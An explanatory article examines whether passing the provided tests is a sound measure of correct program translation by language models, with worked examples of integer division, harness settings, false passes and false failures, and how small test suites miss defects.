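# Passing the provided tests as the measure of correct code translation, and what it misses

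## What a correct translation is, and why tests are used to judge it

Code translation means converting a program from one programming language to another while preserving what it does. The demand comes largely from old software that still runs but few people can maintain. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, spent about $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java, according to *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020). For a long time, automatic translators were collections of hand-written rewriting rules. Researchers later trained statistical models and neural networks for the task, and large language models now translate functions and whole classes. None of these models guarantees correct output, so every translation needs to be checked, usually by running the new program on a set of tests.

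A small case shows what there is to check. Lachaux and colleagues print this function in C++, which serves here as the source program, the original that a translation has to match:

```cpp
int compute_average(int a, int b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

Their system, TransCoder, first translated the body into Python as `return (a + b) / 2`. The text is the same and the behaviour differs. C++ drops the fraction when it divides one integer by another, so the average of 3 and 4 comes out as 3; Python's `/` keeps the fraction and gives 3.5. Another candidate from the same system used Python's integer division:

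```python
def compute_average(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2
```

For 3 and 4 this returns 3, as it should, and the paper lists it as an accurate translation. It is accurate as long as the sum is not negative. For −3 and 0, C++ rounds towards zero and returns −1, while Python's `//` rounds down and returns −2. `int((a + b) / 2)` agrees with the C++ in both cases.

### Behavioural equivalence

The second candidate does not meet the standard of behavioural equivalence, which requires a translation to show the same observable behaviour as the source program on every valid input. Observable behaviour is what a user or another program can detect, such as returned values, printed text and changes to files or to data that the caller passed in, but not variable names or code layout. An input is valid if the source program has a defined behaviour on it. For `compute_average`, that excludes pairs whose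 sum is too large for a C++ `int`, because the C++ standard prescribes no result there (this is called undefined behaviour), so a translation has nothing to match.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation*, put this definition in symbols. Write P for the source program, Q for the translation and D(P) for the set of valid inputs of P. Then Q is a correct translation if

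Q(t) = P(t) for every t in D(P).

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether two programs are equivalent. For any program R, let F be a function that runs R and then returns 0, and let G be a function that returns 0 immediately. F and G are equivalent exactly when R stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) includes a version checked by computer in the proof assistant Rocq.

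The theorem rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but proofs about particular pairs are still possible. For `compute_average`, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. Exhaustive checking is also sometimes possible in principle. With 32-bit integers, the function has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ valid input pairs, but running them all at a billion per second would take more than 400 years. Most programs accept text, lists or files of any length, so the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

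### The criterion

Testing checks a translation on only some of the valid inputs. A test case consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give for it, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. The oracle is whatever determines the correct output. It may be a value recorded in advance, a trusted reference solution, or the source program itself, run on the same input. The provided tests are the suite that comes with the benchmark or software project, and they are used to judge whether the translation is correct.

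A translation Q with test inputs t₁, …, tₙ and expected outputs e₁, …, eₙ passes if

- Q builds, and
- for every i from 1 to n, Q ends within the time limit on tᵢ, throws no exception, and gives the output eᵢ.

The conditions apply in order. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failed translations by the first condition they break: a compilation error, a runtime error, or a functional error if the program runs to the end but gives the wrong output. A translation with none of these errors counts as a success. *Boosting Automatic Java-to-Cangjie Translation with Multi-Stage LLM Training and Error Repair* (2026), which covers translation into Huawei's language Cangjie, takes the source program's output as correct and treats one failed run or one differing output as proof that the two programs are not equivalent. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation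 with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) likewise counts a translation as successful only if it passes every test the benchmark supplies.

The link with equivalence is now easy to see. Suppose that every test input is valid and that every expected output is what the source program really gives, so that eᵢ = P(tᵢ). Call the set of test inputs T. The condition on outputs then becomes

Q(t) = P(t) for every t in T,

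which is the definition of a correct translation with the finite set T in place of D(P). (The time limit is an extra demand, since equivalence as defined above puts no bound on speed.) The evidence is therefore lopsided. One wrong output on a valid input refutes equivalence for good, whereas any number of right ones leaves the untested inputs open. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, accordingly describe a benchmark's tests as an "(incomplete) semantic specification" of the target code.

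This leads to two kinds of error. A false pass is a wrong translation that the check accepts. *SUT* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a test suite for basic language features, which includes a one-line C++ division function tested on 9 divided by 2, by 3 and by 4. A Python translation that uses `//` returns the expected 4, 3 and 2 and passes. Given −9 and 2, however, it returns −5 where the C++ returns −4. A false failure is a correct translation that the check rejects. If the expected average of 3 and 4 were wrongly recorded as 3.5, the correct `int((a + b) / 2)` would fail. A correct translation could also fail because the time limit was set for fast C++ and is too short for Python.

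The probability of a false pass is easy to calculate for random tests. Let δ be the probability that the two programs disagree on a randomly drawn input. The chance that m independent tests all miss the difference is then (1 − δ)ᵐ, as *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) sets out. The `//` version of `compute_average` is wrong when the sum is negative and odd, which is about a quarter of cases if both arguments are drawn evenly from a range centred on zero. Ten random tests would miss this error about 6% of the time. A defect that affects one input in a thousand would escape 500 random tests about 61% of the time. The paper argues that most real defects affect a sizable share of inputs, so a few hundred tests are strong evidence. That may well be right for many programs, but the formula assumes that the inputs are drawn at random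 from the range that matters. The three division tests above use only positive numbers, so they cannot expose the error.

### What the criterion replaced

Earlier studies scored a translation without running it, by comparing its text with a reference translation, usually one written by a programmer. The strictest comparison is exact match, the share of translations identical to the reference. In *Tree-to-tree Neural Networks for Program Translation*, Chen, Liu and Song (2018) made exact match their main metric but noted that it underestimates accuracy, because a program can differ from the reference and still do the same thing.

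BLEU, a score from the machine translation of human languages, gives partial credit. It breaks both texts into tokens (names, operators, brackets) and computes P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄, the shares of single tokens and of runs of two, three and four tokens that the translation has in common with the reference. The score is

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄)),

where BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. It runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers. With `int((a + b) / 2)` as the reference, the wrong `(a + b) / 2` scores well because nearly all of its tokens match. A correct version that renames the arguments and stores the sum in a variable first would score much lower.

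Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, found the same thing in real translations from Java to C#. A translation that did not compile because of a misplaced brace scored 0.673, while a correct one that used a different kind of loop from the reference scored 0.4. An experienced developer rated 375 translations from each system for whether they did the same job as the reference. BLEU correlated only moderately with these ratings, at 0.52 and 0.57 for two of the systems. The strongest evidence came when the researchers shuffled pieces of one system's translations in a way that left the average BLEU score unchanged. The average rating fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

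*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) was one attempt to build a better text score. It gives keywords extra weight and also compares the programs' syntax trees and how values flow between variables. The paper's motivating example is a function that returns the wrong variable but still gets a BLEU score of 95.47 and a perfect syntax match.

The other response was to run the code. Lachaux and colleagues introduced computational accuracy, the share of translations that give the same outputs as the reference on every test input. They collected functions that a programming website offers in C++, Java and Python, and tested each on ten inputs, mostly generated at random. In *Deep learning to translate between programming languages* (2020), its announcement of TransCoder, Facebook AI promised to share the tests and scripts with other researchers. The table gives TransCoder's results under all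 three measures.

| Direction | Exact match (%) | BLEU | Computational accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 |
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 |

Exact match with a reference translation is a poor measure of correctness. From C++ to Java, 3.1% of the translations matched the reference and 60.9% passed the tests, so exact match rejected about 19 of every 20 translations that behaved as expected on the test inputs.

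The case against BLEU is weaker here than the paper suggests. Lachaux and colleagues write that BLEU does not correlate well with computational accuracy, but both measures rank the six directions in the same order, with a correlation of about 0.98. BLEU is misleading in this table about level and spread. A score of 64.6 sounds tolerable for a direction in which three out of four translations failed, and BLEU varies by 32 points where computational accuracy varies by 56. Six averages from a single system are also weak evidence on whether BLEU can separate a right translation from a wrong one, or a better system from a worse one.

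Later studies address those questions more directly, and their results count against text scores. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) looked at individual translations in the special case of turning machine code back into a higher-level form. They generated 1,024 random C programs that each compute a checksum, had a language model translate the compiled versions back, and compared the checksums. Among the outputs that compiled, the correlation between text similarity and a correct checksum ranged from −0.13 to 0.35, depending on the score and the compiler setting. In one setting, the failures averaged slightly higher than the successes on the simplest form of BLEU.

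Text-similarity scores can also rank systems in the wrong order. Ke and colleagues tested translation from C to CUDA, Nvidia's language for graphics processors. The specialised model CodeRosetta scored higher than GPT-4o on BLEU, 83.4 to 76.3, but passed the tests on only 76.0% of functions, compared with 83.7% for GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues found two systems with similar CodeBLEU scores for translation between Java and C#. One passed the tests on about a fifth of its translations and the other on more than 95%. Passing translations did have higher CodeBLEU scores on average than failing ones, so textual similarity is some evidence of correctness, but not enough to judge whether a translation is correct.

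Tests have clear advantages over these alternatives. Once written, they can check thousands of translations without human judgement. Differences in style don't affect the result, so a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compute the same thing are scored the same, whatever the variables are called. Tests also catch the misplaced brace, the wrong return variable and the `/` that keeps a fraction it should have dropped, provided that some test input exposes the error.

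The older scores are still in use despite these advantages. *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation* (2025) found that 42.1% of the studies it covered used BLEU and 29.8% used computational accuracy. BLEU remains common partly because it needs only two pieces of text, whereas a test run needs test cases, a compiler or interpreter for each language, and every library the program depends on. Ren and colleagues objected to computational accuracy on these grounds in 2020, and Qi and colleagues, who prefer tests, concede that the set-up becomes too demanding for code with complex dependencies.

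## From building and running one program to a reported success rate

The harness is the set of scripts that builds a translation, runs it on the tests and records the outcome. Whoever writes it has to make choices that have little to do with translation, such as how to find the code in a model's answer, which compiler options to use and how long to wait for a result. Some of these choices change a success rate by more than the gap between two competing models.

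### One translation through the harness

Take this Python program, which reads two whole numbers between 1 and 30,000 and prints the diagonal of a rectangle with those sides, rounded down:

```python
import math
a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(int(math.sqrt(a * a + b * b)))
```

Suppose that a language model, asked for a C version, answers with a sentence of introduction followed by this program:

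```c
#include <stdio.h>
#include <math.h>

int main(void) {
    int a, b;
    scanf("%d %d", &a, &b);
    printf("%d\n", (int) sqrt(a * a + b * b));
    return 0;
}
```

The two programs print the same number for every valid input, so the translation is correct.

The harness first has to extract the code from the model's answer, since a C compiler would treat an introductory sentence as a syntax error. Models often put Markdown fences (lines of backticks) before and after the code, but not reliably. The extractor in *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) scores every line of the answer. Brackets, operators, programming keywords and a semicolon at the end raise the score, while bullet points and phrases that typically open an explanation lower it. For Java, the script also renames the main class to match the file name, as the compiler requires, and immediately records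 a failure if it finds no main class.

The next step is to build the program, here with `gcc main.c -o main`. The build fails if the compiler finds a mistake in the code, or if the linker, which connects the program to the libraries it uses, can't find something the program needs. In both cases, the harness records a compilation error and doesn't run the tests.

Python has no separate build step, and studies classify its syntax errors differently. Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, checked Python syntax with a tool before running the program and recorded any mistake as a compilation error. Lachaux and colleagues ran the program directly and recorded such mistakes as runtime errors. Their results for TransCoder therefore show no compilation errors and 36.5% runtime errors from C++ to Python, compared with 27.2% compilation errors and 4.4% runtime errors from C++ to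 Java.

If the build succeeds, the harness runs the program on the first test input. For CodeNet and AVATAR, two collections of solutions to programming contest problems, it feeds in the input as text and captures what the program prints. For EvalPlus, a collection of Python functions, the tests call the translated function directly. An uncaught exception or a crash counts as a runtime error. The harness also stops any program that exceeds the time limit. Pan and colleagues count programs that do not finish separately, whether they loop forever or wait for input that never arrives, while Kowalczuk and colleagues count them as runtime errors.

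A time limit can be so generous that it stops little except endless loops. *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allows 180 seconds and 4,096 MB of memory, although its ordinary tests take 0.09 seconds on average. In one of its examples, CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini translated a program for the greatest common divisor from C++ to Python. Both translations took about 0.02 seconds on small tests. On two numbers of about 2.1 billion, GPT-4o-mini's translation still took 0.02 seconds, but CodeLlama's took 11.20 because the model had moved a step out of the loop. Under a ten-second limit, CodeLlama's translation would pass or fail depending on which numbers the tests contain.

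Finally, the harness compares the program's output with the expected output, perhaps after removing differences caused by the operating system. Any remaining difference is a functional error, which some papers call a test failure or a wrong output. Given 3 and 4, the C program prints 5 and passes this test. It counts as a success once it passes all the other tests too.

Because the label usually records only the first error, a program with a missing import and a wrong formula counts as a compilation error, and the wrong formula goes unrecorded. Kowalczuk and colleagues saw this when they gave models one chance to correct their errors. Codestral, a model trained on code, removed many unused imports and variables that the Go compiler had rejected, and some of those programs then turned out to have logical errors. A low share of functional errors is therefore weak evidence that a model gets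 the logic right.

### Success rates in 2023 and since

A lot of later work builds on the study by Pan and colleagues, who collected 1,700 programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Some came from benchmarks and others from two real projects, Apache Commons CLI and Click, which both handle command-line options. Each of seven models attempted 6,197 translations, 43,379 in total. As is usual, a translation counted as successful if it compiled, ran and passed the existing tests. GPT-4 succeeded on 47.3% of its translations, StarCoder on 14.5%, and the other five models on between 2.1% and 8.1%.

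| Dataset | Translations per model | Tests | GPT-4 success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 4,000 | 1,000 | 82.0 |
| AVATAR | 1,996 | 6,255 | 61.5 |
| EvalPlus | 164 | 2,682 | 79.3 |
| Commons CLI | 22 | 310 | 13.6 |
| Click | 15 | 611 | 0.0 |

Of the failures, 77.8% were compilation errors, 8.4% runtime errors, 13.4% functional errors and 0.4% programs that did not terminate. These shares pool all seven models, so they are a poor guide to how GPT-4, the best model of the time, failed. GPT-4 produced only 1,558 failures, less than 5% of the total going by the success rates in the paper. Eight people spent about 630 hours examining those failures and found a more even mix. Violations of the target language's rules, such as Go's ban on unused imports, made up 24.3% of the bugs, and errors in reading the input made up another 18.1%.

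Scores on the same benchmarks have since risen. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, sampled CodeNet, AVATAR and EvalPlus in the same way as Pan and colleagues and had GPT-4o translate the samples. About 600 of 6,164 translations failed, a success rate of around 90%, compared with about 75% for GPT-4 on these three datasets in 2023. The prompts and scripts were not identical, so the change of model may not account for the whole gain.

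Progress on the TransCoder problems looks similar. TransCoder averaged 46% over its six translation directions in 2020. On a cleaned-up version of that test set, Fan and colleagues measured 89.79% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. Gong and colleagues report 95.5% for Claude 4 in its reasoning mode, on 1,000 tasks selected from the same source. Small models that run on a user's own hardware score much lower. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested eight, and the best, Codestral, succeeded on 61.31% of translations from CodeNet and 49.66% from AVATAR. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, but those models have little room to improve on single functions and short programs.

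One comparison suggests that the benchmarks themselves account for some of the remaining failures. Fan and colleagues also ran a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 90.09% on the TransCoder problems and 93.23% on another benchmark, G-TransEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 92.86% on G-TransEval. It is more likely that both models are close to a limit set by the benchmarks than that more than two years of progress made no difference to translating short functions.

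The results by direction support this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed on 99.25% of G-TransEval translations from C++ to Python but only 76.33% from Python to C++, and almost all the rest failed to build. C++ functions must declare their types, and the benchmark's tests can call a function only if the types match. Fan and colleagues show a translation from JavaScript to C# that takes and returns arrays (`int[]`) where the tests expect lists (`List<int>`). Such mismatches made up 35.45% of the failures they inspected on G-TransEval. It is debatable whether such a translation is wrong. A caller that needs a list cannot use it, but nothing in the JavaScript determines which type the model should use.

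Supplying the signature means the model doesn't have to guess it, which can greatly change the score. CodeGeeX, a model trained for code translation, scored 25.6% on its developers' own benchmark when the prompt included the expected answer's imports, class declaration and method signature. Pan and colleagues measured 0.02% when the prompt left these out.

### Correct programs that fail

The C program for the diagonal is correct, but a harness that builds it with `gcc main.c -o main` records a compilation error. On a typical Linux system, the square root function is in a separate mathematics library, and the linker searches that library only if the command ends in `-lm`.

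Rabbi and colleagues looked for failures like this one in 150 of GPT-4o's roughly 600 failed translations, reading the compiler's messages, then the program's output, then the harness settings. They attributed a failure to the evaluation if changing only the settings made the program compile and pass. Missing linker flags caused some of these failures. Besides `-lm`, C programs needed flags for the libraries GMP (very large integers) and OpenSSL (cryptography).

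Time limits were the other main fault in the harness, because benchmarks often apply the source language's limit to a slower target language. Rabbi and colleagues recommend adjusting the limit to the target language, which would help, but someone still has to decide how much extra time to allow. Gong and colleagues found that 23.5% of the translations that passed needed more than twice the time or memory of the best one for the same task. Some of these were slow because of a poor choice of algorithm or data structure, not because of the language.

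Text around the code can also cause failures, and some models add it more often than others. When the prompt asked for code only, fewer than 1% of the answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder contained stray text, compared with about 5% of those from Magicoder. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured how such text affects a success rate by applying four extraction rules to the same answers. The table shows results for three of their eight models.

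| Extraction rule | Codestral (%) | Dolphin-Mixtral (%) | Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fences only | 23.68 | 24.43 | 11.25 |
| Also remove lines with known opening phrases | 53.30 | 26.02 | 17.41 |
| Keep only blocks marked as the target language | 53.57 | 25.25 | 0.00 |
| Score every line | 56.29 | 27.53 | 17.91 |

Codestral's success rate is slightly lower than Dolphin-Mixtral's with the simplest rule, but twice as high with the best one. The models' answers are the same in both rows, so the first row mainly reflects how often Codestral adds explanations. Llama 3 scores zero with the third rule, although more than a sixth of its answers contain a program that passes.

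The last case that Rabbi and colleagues describe is harder to classify. Some translations define a function with the right logic but never call it, so the program runs and prints nothing. A Python translation might consist of

```python
def solve():
    a, b = map(int, input().split())
    print(a + b)
```

without a final line `solve()`. A simple script can detect this and add the call. By the definition of equivalence, however, the verdict is right. The source program prints a sum and the translation does not. It also fails the paper's own test for blaming the evaluation, because the remedy changes the translation. The paper accordingly files it under behaviour that depends on the model, together with stray text, errors in converted tests, and C programs that reserve more than 16 GB of memory because the source program used very large global arrays.

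The study's abstract refers to a "significant number" of correct translations that fail, but the study gives no overall count of these false failures among the 150 inspected cases. All of these cases came from GPT-4o, so the mix of failures may differ for other models. Three people each examined a separate part of the sample, so nobody checked whether two of them would have classified the same case the same way. The frequency of missing calls is also uncertain, because the text gives it as below 1% and the table as about 5%.

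As a rough upper limit, false failures would make up about a tenth of the correct translations if all 600 failures were false and every pass were correct. The real share for GPT-4o must be well below that, since the paper also describes genuine errors, such as computing a different remainder for a negative number. Pan and colleagues had already put 5.1% of the bugs they labelled in GPT-4's translations into a residual category for problems with their own set-up, such as a lack of memory. False failures on this scale matter little when half of all translations fail, but much more when only a tenth do.

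### From verdicts to a percentage

A success rate is usually the share of translations that pass all their tests. The alternative is the share of individual tests passed, and the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. For example, two systems might each translate ten programs with ten tests apiece. The first passes every test on five programs and none on the other five, while the second passes nine tests on every program. The second system passes more of the tests, 90% to 50%, but the first has more programs that pass all their tests, 50% to zero.

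The all-tests rule makes sense for someone who wants to replace the old program, since a single wrong output shows that the translation is not equivalent. Each added test makes the rule stricter, and Pan and colleagues found that failures were more common among programs with more tests. CodeNet has one test per program, so the two ways of counting give the same result there.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Computational accuracy at k counts a source program as solved if at least one of k translations passes. Lachaux and colleagues generated multiple translations with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable outputs. From Java to Python, TransCoder succeeded on 35.0% of functions with a single output and on 68.7% when any of 25 could count. With ten outputs, it succeeded on 64.4% when any of them could count, but on 49.0% when only the one the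 model rated most probable could. The 15-point difference comes from using the tests to pick out translations that the model had ranked lower.

Pass@k is the same idea for outputs that a model generates independently at random. Testing only k outputs per program would give a noisy estimate, so the usual method is to generate a larger number n, count the number c that pass, and work out how often a random selection of k would contain at least one of them:

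pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, and the fraction is the probability that all k selected outputs fail. If three of ten outputs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The reported figure is the average over all programs.

A metric's name is not a reliable guide to what a paper measured. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues use "Pass@1" for the share of translations that compile, and "Success@1" for those that also pass the tests. A reader could easily mistake their highest Pass@1, 61.8%, for a success rate. A success rate after repair also differs from a first-attempt rate. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Codestral's rate rose from 56.29% to 70.33% after one round of feedback from the harness, which showed the model the error messages and, for failed tests, the expected outputs. Kowalczuk and colleagues rightly give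 this second-attempt result a separate name, the debugging success rate.

The success rate also depends on which programs count and how much weight each gets. GPT-4's 47.3% is the plain average of the five rates in the table above, so 15 files from Click have the same influence as 4,000 translations from CodeNet. If every translation counts equally, the rate is 74.9% (4,639 of 6,197). Weighting the datasets equally makes some sense if real projects matter most, but then a large part of the headline figure depends on 37 files.

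Another problem with the success rate for Commons CLI is that, according to Pan and colleagues, no translation from the two real projects got as far as the tests. The 13.6% corresponds to three of 22 files, evidently the three that compiled: an exception class, an interface and a small utility class. These files met the first part of the definition of success but were never tested.

Leaving programs out can raise or lower the success rate. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the source programs through their harness before translating them, and removed the 54 of AVATAR's 499 that did not compile, crashed or failed their own tests. If they had kept them, a system that reproduced every source program faithfully, including its faults, could have scored at most about 89%.

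Gong and colleagues removed tasks for a different reason. Their benchmark is about speed, so they dropped tasks that no model solved and tasks where all translations ran quickly or used similar resources. Dropping unsolved tasks can only raise the success rate, so Claude 4's 95.5% is higher than it would be with those tasks included. The other two filters could have raised or lowered it.

Chance also affects the success rate, especially in small datasets. GPT-4's 79.3% on EvalPlus, measured on 164 programs, has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. A model's output also varies between runs. Fan and colleagues averaged three runs, while Kowalczuk and colleagues ran each task once and gave no margins of error. The 0.37-point difference between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-3.5-turbo on G-TransEval is too small to show which is better.

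### The observed rate and the true one

False passes and false failures enter a success rate in a simple way. Let a be the share of translations that are truly correct. Let f be the false-failure rate, the share of correct translations that the harness rejects, and g the false-pass rate, the share of wrong translations that it accepts. Out of all translations, a(1 − f) are correct and pass, and (1 − a)g are wrong and pass. The harness cannot tell these two groups apart, so the published figure is their sum:

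observed rate = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

With f = 0.05 for both, a worse system can come out ahead of a better one:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct (a) | 80% | 70% |
| False-pass rate (g) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Correct and accepted | 76% | 66.5% |
| Wrong and accepted | 6% | 18% |
| Observed rate | 82% | 84.5% |
| Share of accepted translations that are wrong | 7.3% | 21.3% |

System B's pass rate is 2.5 points higher than System A's, but its share of correct translations is ten points lower. The last row is the relevant one for a user who intends to keep every translation that passes. About one in 14 of the passing translations from System A is wrong, compared with more than one in five from System B.

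The reversal requires the two systems to have different error rates. If f and g are the same for both, the formula can be rearranged as g + (1 − f − g)a. This increases with a as long as f and g add up to less than 1, so the better system still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. With f = 0.05 and g = 0.30, a true difference of ten points appears as 6.5 points.

Even when f and g are the same for every system, they also distort the reported success rates, in a direction that depends on how good the system is. A system with 30% correct translations appears to have 49.5%, while one with 95% appears to have 91.75%. Weak systems score too high because they produce many wrong translations that can pass the tests, while strong systems score too low because nearly all their translations are correct and some of these fail, which limits even a perfect system to a score of 1 − f.

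An observed rate can be converted into a true one only if f and g are known:

a = (observed rate − g) / (1 − f − g).

If the observed success rate is 90% and f = 0.05, the true share of correct translations is 94.7% when g = 0, 92.3% when g = 0.30 and 85.7% when g = 0.60. A 90% success rate may therefore be too low or too high.

Both error rates vary between systems. The extraction results give an example for f. Of the translations that pass under the best extraction rule, removing only the fences rejects about 58% of Codestral's but 11% of Dolphin-Mixtral's, which is enough to rank Codestral, the better model, below Dolphin-Mixtral.

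Better models may also have a higher g, because a translation that does not compile can never be a false pass. In the study by Kowalczuk and colleagues, 76% of the translations by the weakest model, Dolphin-Phi-2, failed to compile, so most of its wrong translations could not be accepted. For Codestral, the figure was 14%. As models make fewer errors that a compiler catches, a larger share of their wrong translations build, run and give the right output on most inputs. The false-pass rate then depends on whether the tests include an input where the output is wrong.

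## Which inputs the tests run, and which they never reach

### Where the inputs come from

The tests for TransCoder run each function on ten random inputs. Lachaux and colleagues matched the inputs to the parameter types in the Java version of the function and stored them in a script that compares the translation with the reference function. They checked each script by putting a second copy of the reference in the translation's place, and discarded any script that did not get a perfect score within ten seconds.

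Types alone are a poor guide to useful inputs. One function in the set checks whether a number written as a string is divisible by 13, and others expect a string containing a binary number. On random text, such a function might return `False` every time, and a translation consisting only of `return False` would then pass. The generator therefore alternates between three sets of characters for strings: letters and the space, the ten digits, and only 0 and 1. For arrays of integers, it alternates between the ranges 0 to 100, −100 to 100, and 0 to 1.

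Even with suitable inputs, a function can return the same output every time. About one number in 13 is divisible by 13, so a function that tests for this would return `False` on all ten random numbers about 45% of the time. When a function gave the same output on all ten inputs, Lachaux and colleagues checked its script by hand and changed it if necessary. They did the same for functions that print or modify their arguments, and removed functions that mainly print or write to a file. A function that returned `False` nine times and `True` once did not trigger the hand check, although a translation that always returns `False` would still pass nine of its ten tests.

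These inputs have stayed in use for years. In 2026, Gong and colleagues kept the ten original tests for each of their 1,000 tasks and added ten larger ones to expose slow code. Fan and colleagues list the TransCoder problems, CodeNet and AVATAR among eleven translation benchmarks that at least two studies have used.

The contest websites behind CodeNet and AVATAR run each submitted solution on their own tests. *CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) collects 13.9 million submissions from two such sites, AIZU and AtCoder, and supplies sample inputs and outputs for 98.5% of the programs. The selection that Pan and colleagues used has one test per program. A program that ignores its input and always prints the expected answer would pass a single test, just as a correct translation would. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which translates CodeNet's COBOL programs into C, calls the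 dataset's own tests "overly simplistic" and generates 500 new inputs for each program.

*AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2023) took the tests for 250 problems from the test cases that AtCoder publishes. Pan and colleagues ran about 25 tests per problem on translations of both the Java and the Python solutions, compared with about 16 per function for EvalPlus.

Contest tests are written to catch human mistakes, but they sometimes miss them. *Enhancing LLMs in Long Code Translation through Instrumentation and Program State Alignment* (2025), which builds a benchmark from contest solutions, reports that a significant number of wrong submissions had been marked correct because there were too few tests. Its benchmark keeps only programs from Codeforces, a contest site with more tests per problem. *Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation* (2025) presents another benchmark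 based on Codeforces, for which people prepared test cases that include edge conditions and difficult scenarios.

### What a run of passes proves

By the formula given earlier, a defect that shows on a fraction p of inputs goes undetected in n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and ten tests, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on an unknown failure rate. If a translation failed on 26% of inputs, it would pass ten random tests only about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ten passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. After n passes, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

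The table applies both calculations to the four benchmarks, as if all their tests were independent and random.

| Benchmark | Tests per program | Miss chance, p = 20% | Miss chance, p = 5% | Miss chance, p = 1% | Highest failure rate compatible with all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| TransCoder | 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| EvalPlus | 16 | 3% | 44% | 85% | 17% |
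| AVATAR | 25 | 0.4% | 28% | 78% | 11% |

Every test suite except CodeNet's usually catches a defect that affects a fifth of inputs, but none is likely to catch one that affects a hundredth. Lowering the limit in the last column to 1% would take 299 passing tests, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995. A computer can run that many tests on a short function in seconds, so the suites are small more because of habit or the effort of writing tests than because of the time needed to run them.

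TransCoder's tests come closest to the assumption that inputs are drawn at random, but they alternate between character sets, which makes them weaker against some defects. If a defect shows on 5% of digit strings and on no other strings, only three or four of the ten tests could catch it. It then escapes more than 80% of the time, compared with 60% if all ten tests used digit strings.

Hand-picked tests can find some defects far more easily than randomly chosen ones. A defect that shows only when a 32-bit argument is zero affects one input in 4.3 billion, so random testing would almost never find it. A programmer who knows that zero, the empty list and the largest integer tend to cause trouble will try those first, and the test with zero will find the defect.

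People also pick inputs that resemble one another. The three tests of C++ division mentioned earlier are no more likely to catch an error with negative numbers than one test, and twenty-five tests of the same kind would do no better. A suite's value depends on how many different kinds of input it contains, which can't be determined from the number of tests.

Random generators also miss some inputs. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a file compressor that a system called Syzygy translated from C to Rust. Syzygy's developers reported that the translation passed a million tests on random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. On an empty input, however, the C program writes a final block of data and the Rust program writes nothing. The generator could never produce an empty input, so p was zero and running more of its tests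 would not have revealed this difference.

### Where a wrong formula gives the right answer

Another of Hassnain's examples is a C function that computes the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1). The Rust translation instead sums the first n odd numbers, which gives n².

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source program, n(2n − 1) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| Translation, n² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

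The two formulas agree when 2n² − n = n², which simplifies to n(n − 1) = 0. That leaves 0 and 1 and no other integer. (For negative n, the Rust loop never runs and returns 0, which is wrong as well.)

In terms of p, this defect is very easy to find, because only two of the 513 whole numbers from 0 to 512 fail to expose it. But those two are 0 and 1, which a person might try first because their answers are easy to work out by hand. The system that produced this translation accepted it without comparing the two functions on any value that exposes the error.

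About a third of the integer arrays from TransCoder's generator contain only 0s and 1s, because some functions expect binary digits. These arrays cannot expose a wrong power, since x, x² and x(2x − 1) are all equal when x is 0 or 1. Arrays drawn from the other two ranges can, so a function that works on arrays gets six or seven useful tests of its arithmetic instead of ten.

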